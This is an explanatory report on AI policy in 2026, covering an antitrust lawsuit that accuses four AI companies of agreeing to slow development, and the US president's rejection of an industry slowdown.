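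The critics could still be right about scarce expertise. Few people can test an advanced model, and those checking whether it could help build a weapon have less time to check whether it treats job applicants fairly. But to show that work on superintelligence distracts governments, critics would need a case where a government dropped or delayed a rule on present harms to make room for it. None of the decisions above is such a case, so the evidence for distraction is weak at best.

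### When companies agree to slow down

In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over statements by company leaders. Rival leaders had publicly backed Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. The subscribers, who sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers, allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions worth less.

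According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, but don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the central argument, that antitrust law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

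The plaintiffs also use the companies' talk of competitive pressure as evidence against them. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories meant this pressure as a reason for governments to act, but the plaintiffs cite the statement as a sign that the coordination had begun months before Amodei's essay.

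Under American law the plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. An executive's public endorsement of an essay isn't obviously a promise to anyone, though an illegal agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. Amodei had anticipated this problem, and his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

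The suit doesn't yet show that talk of slowing down has changed what governments do, because private customers brought it and a complaint isn't a ruling. It could still affect what companies say. A lawyer who reads it would probably advise a chief executive not to post "I agree" under a competitor's proposal, even a sensible one. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, is also worried about control, and warned that AI will "spin out of human control" if powerful companies decide how safe it should be through private agreements.

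The plaintiffs would leave the companies free to ask the government for common rules, but the president had already rejected a slowdown. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Lobbying is a poor explanation for this answer, since the heads of four leading companies had just asked for the opposite. But Trump also said that people were warning about things that "won't happen", and someone who believes that has no reason to slow down even without a rival, so his answer is also weak evidence that race talk influenced him. Congress could overrule him, but Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*,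 describes it as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident.
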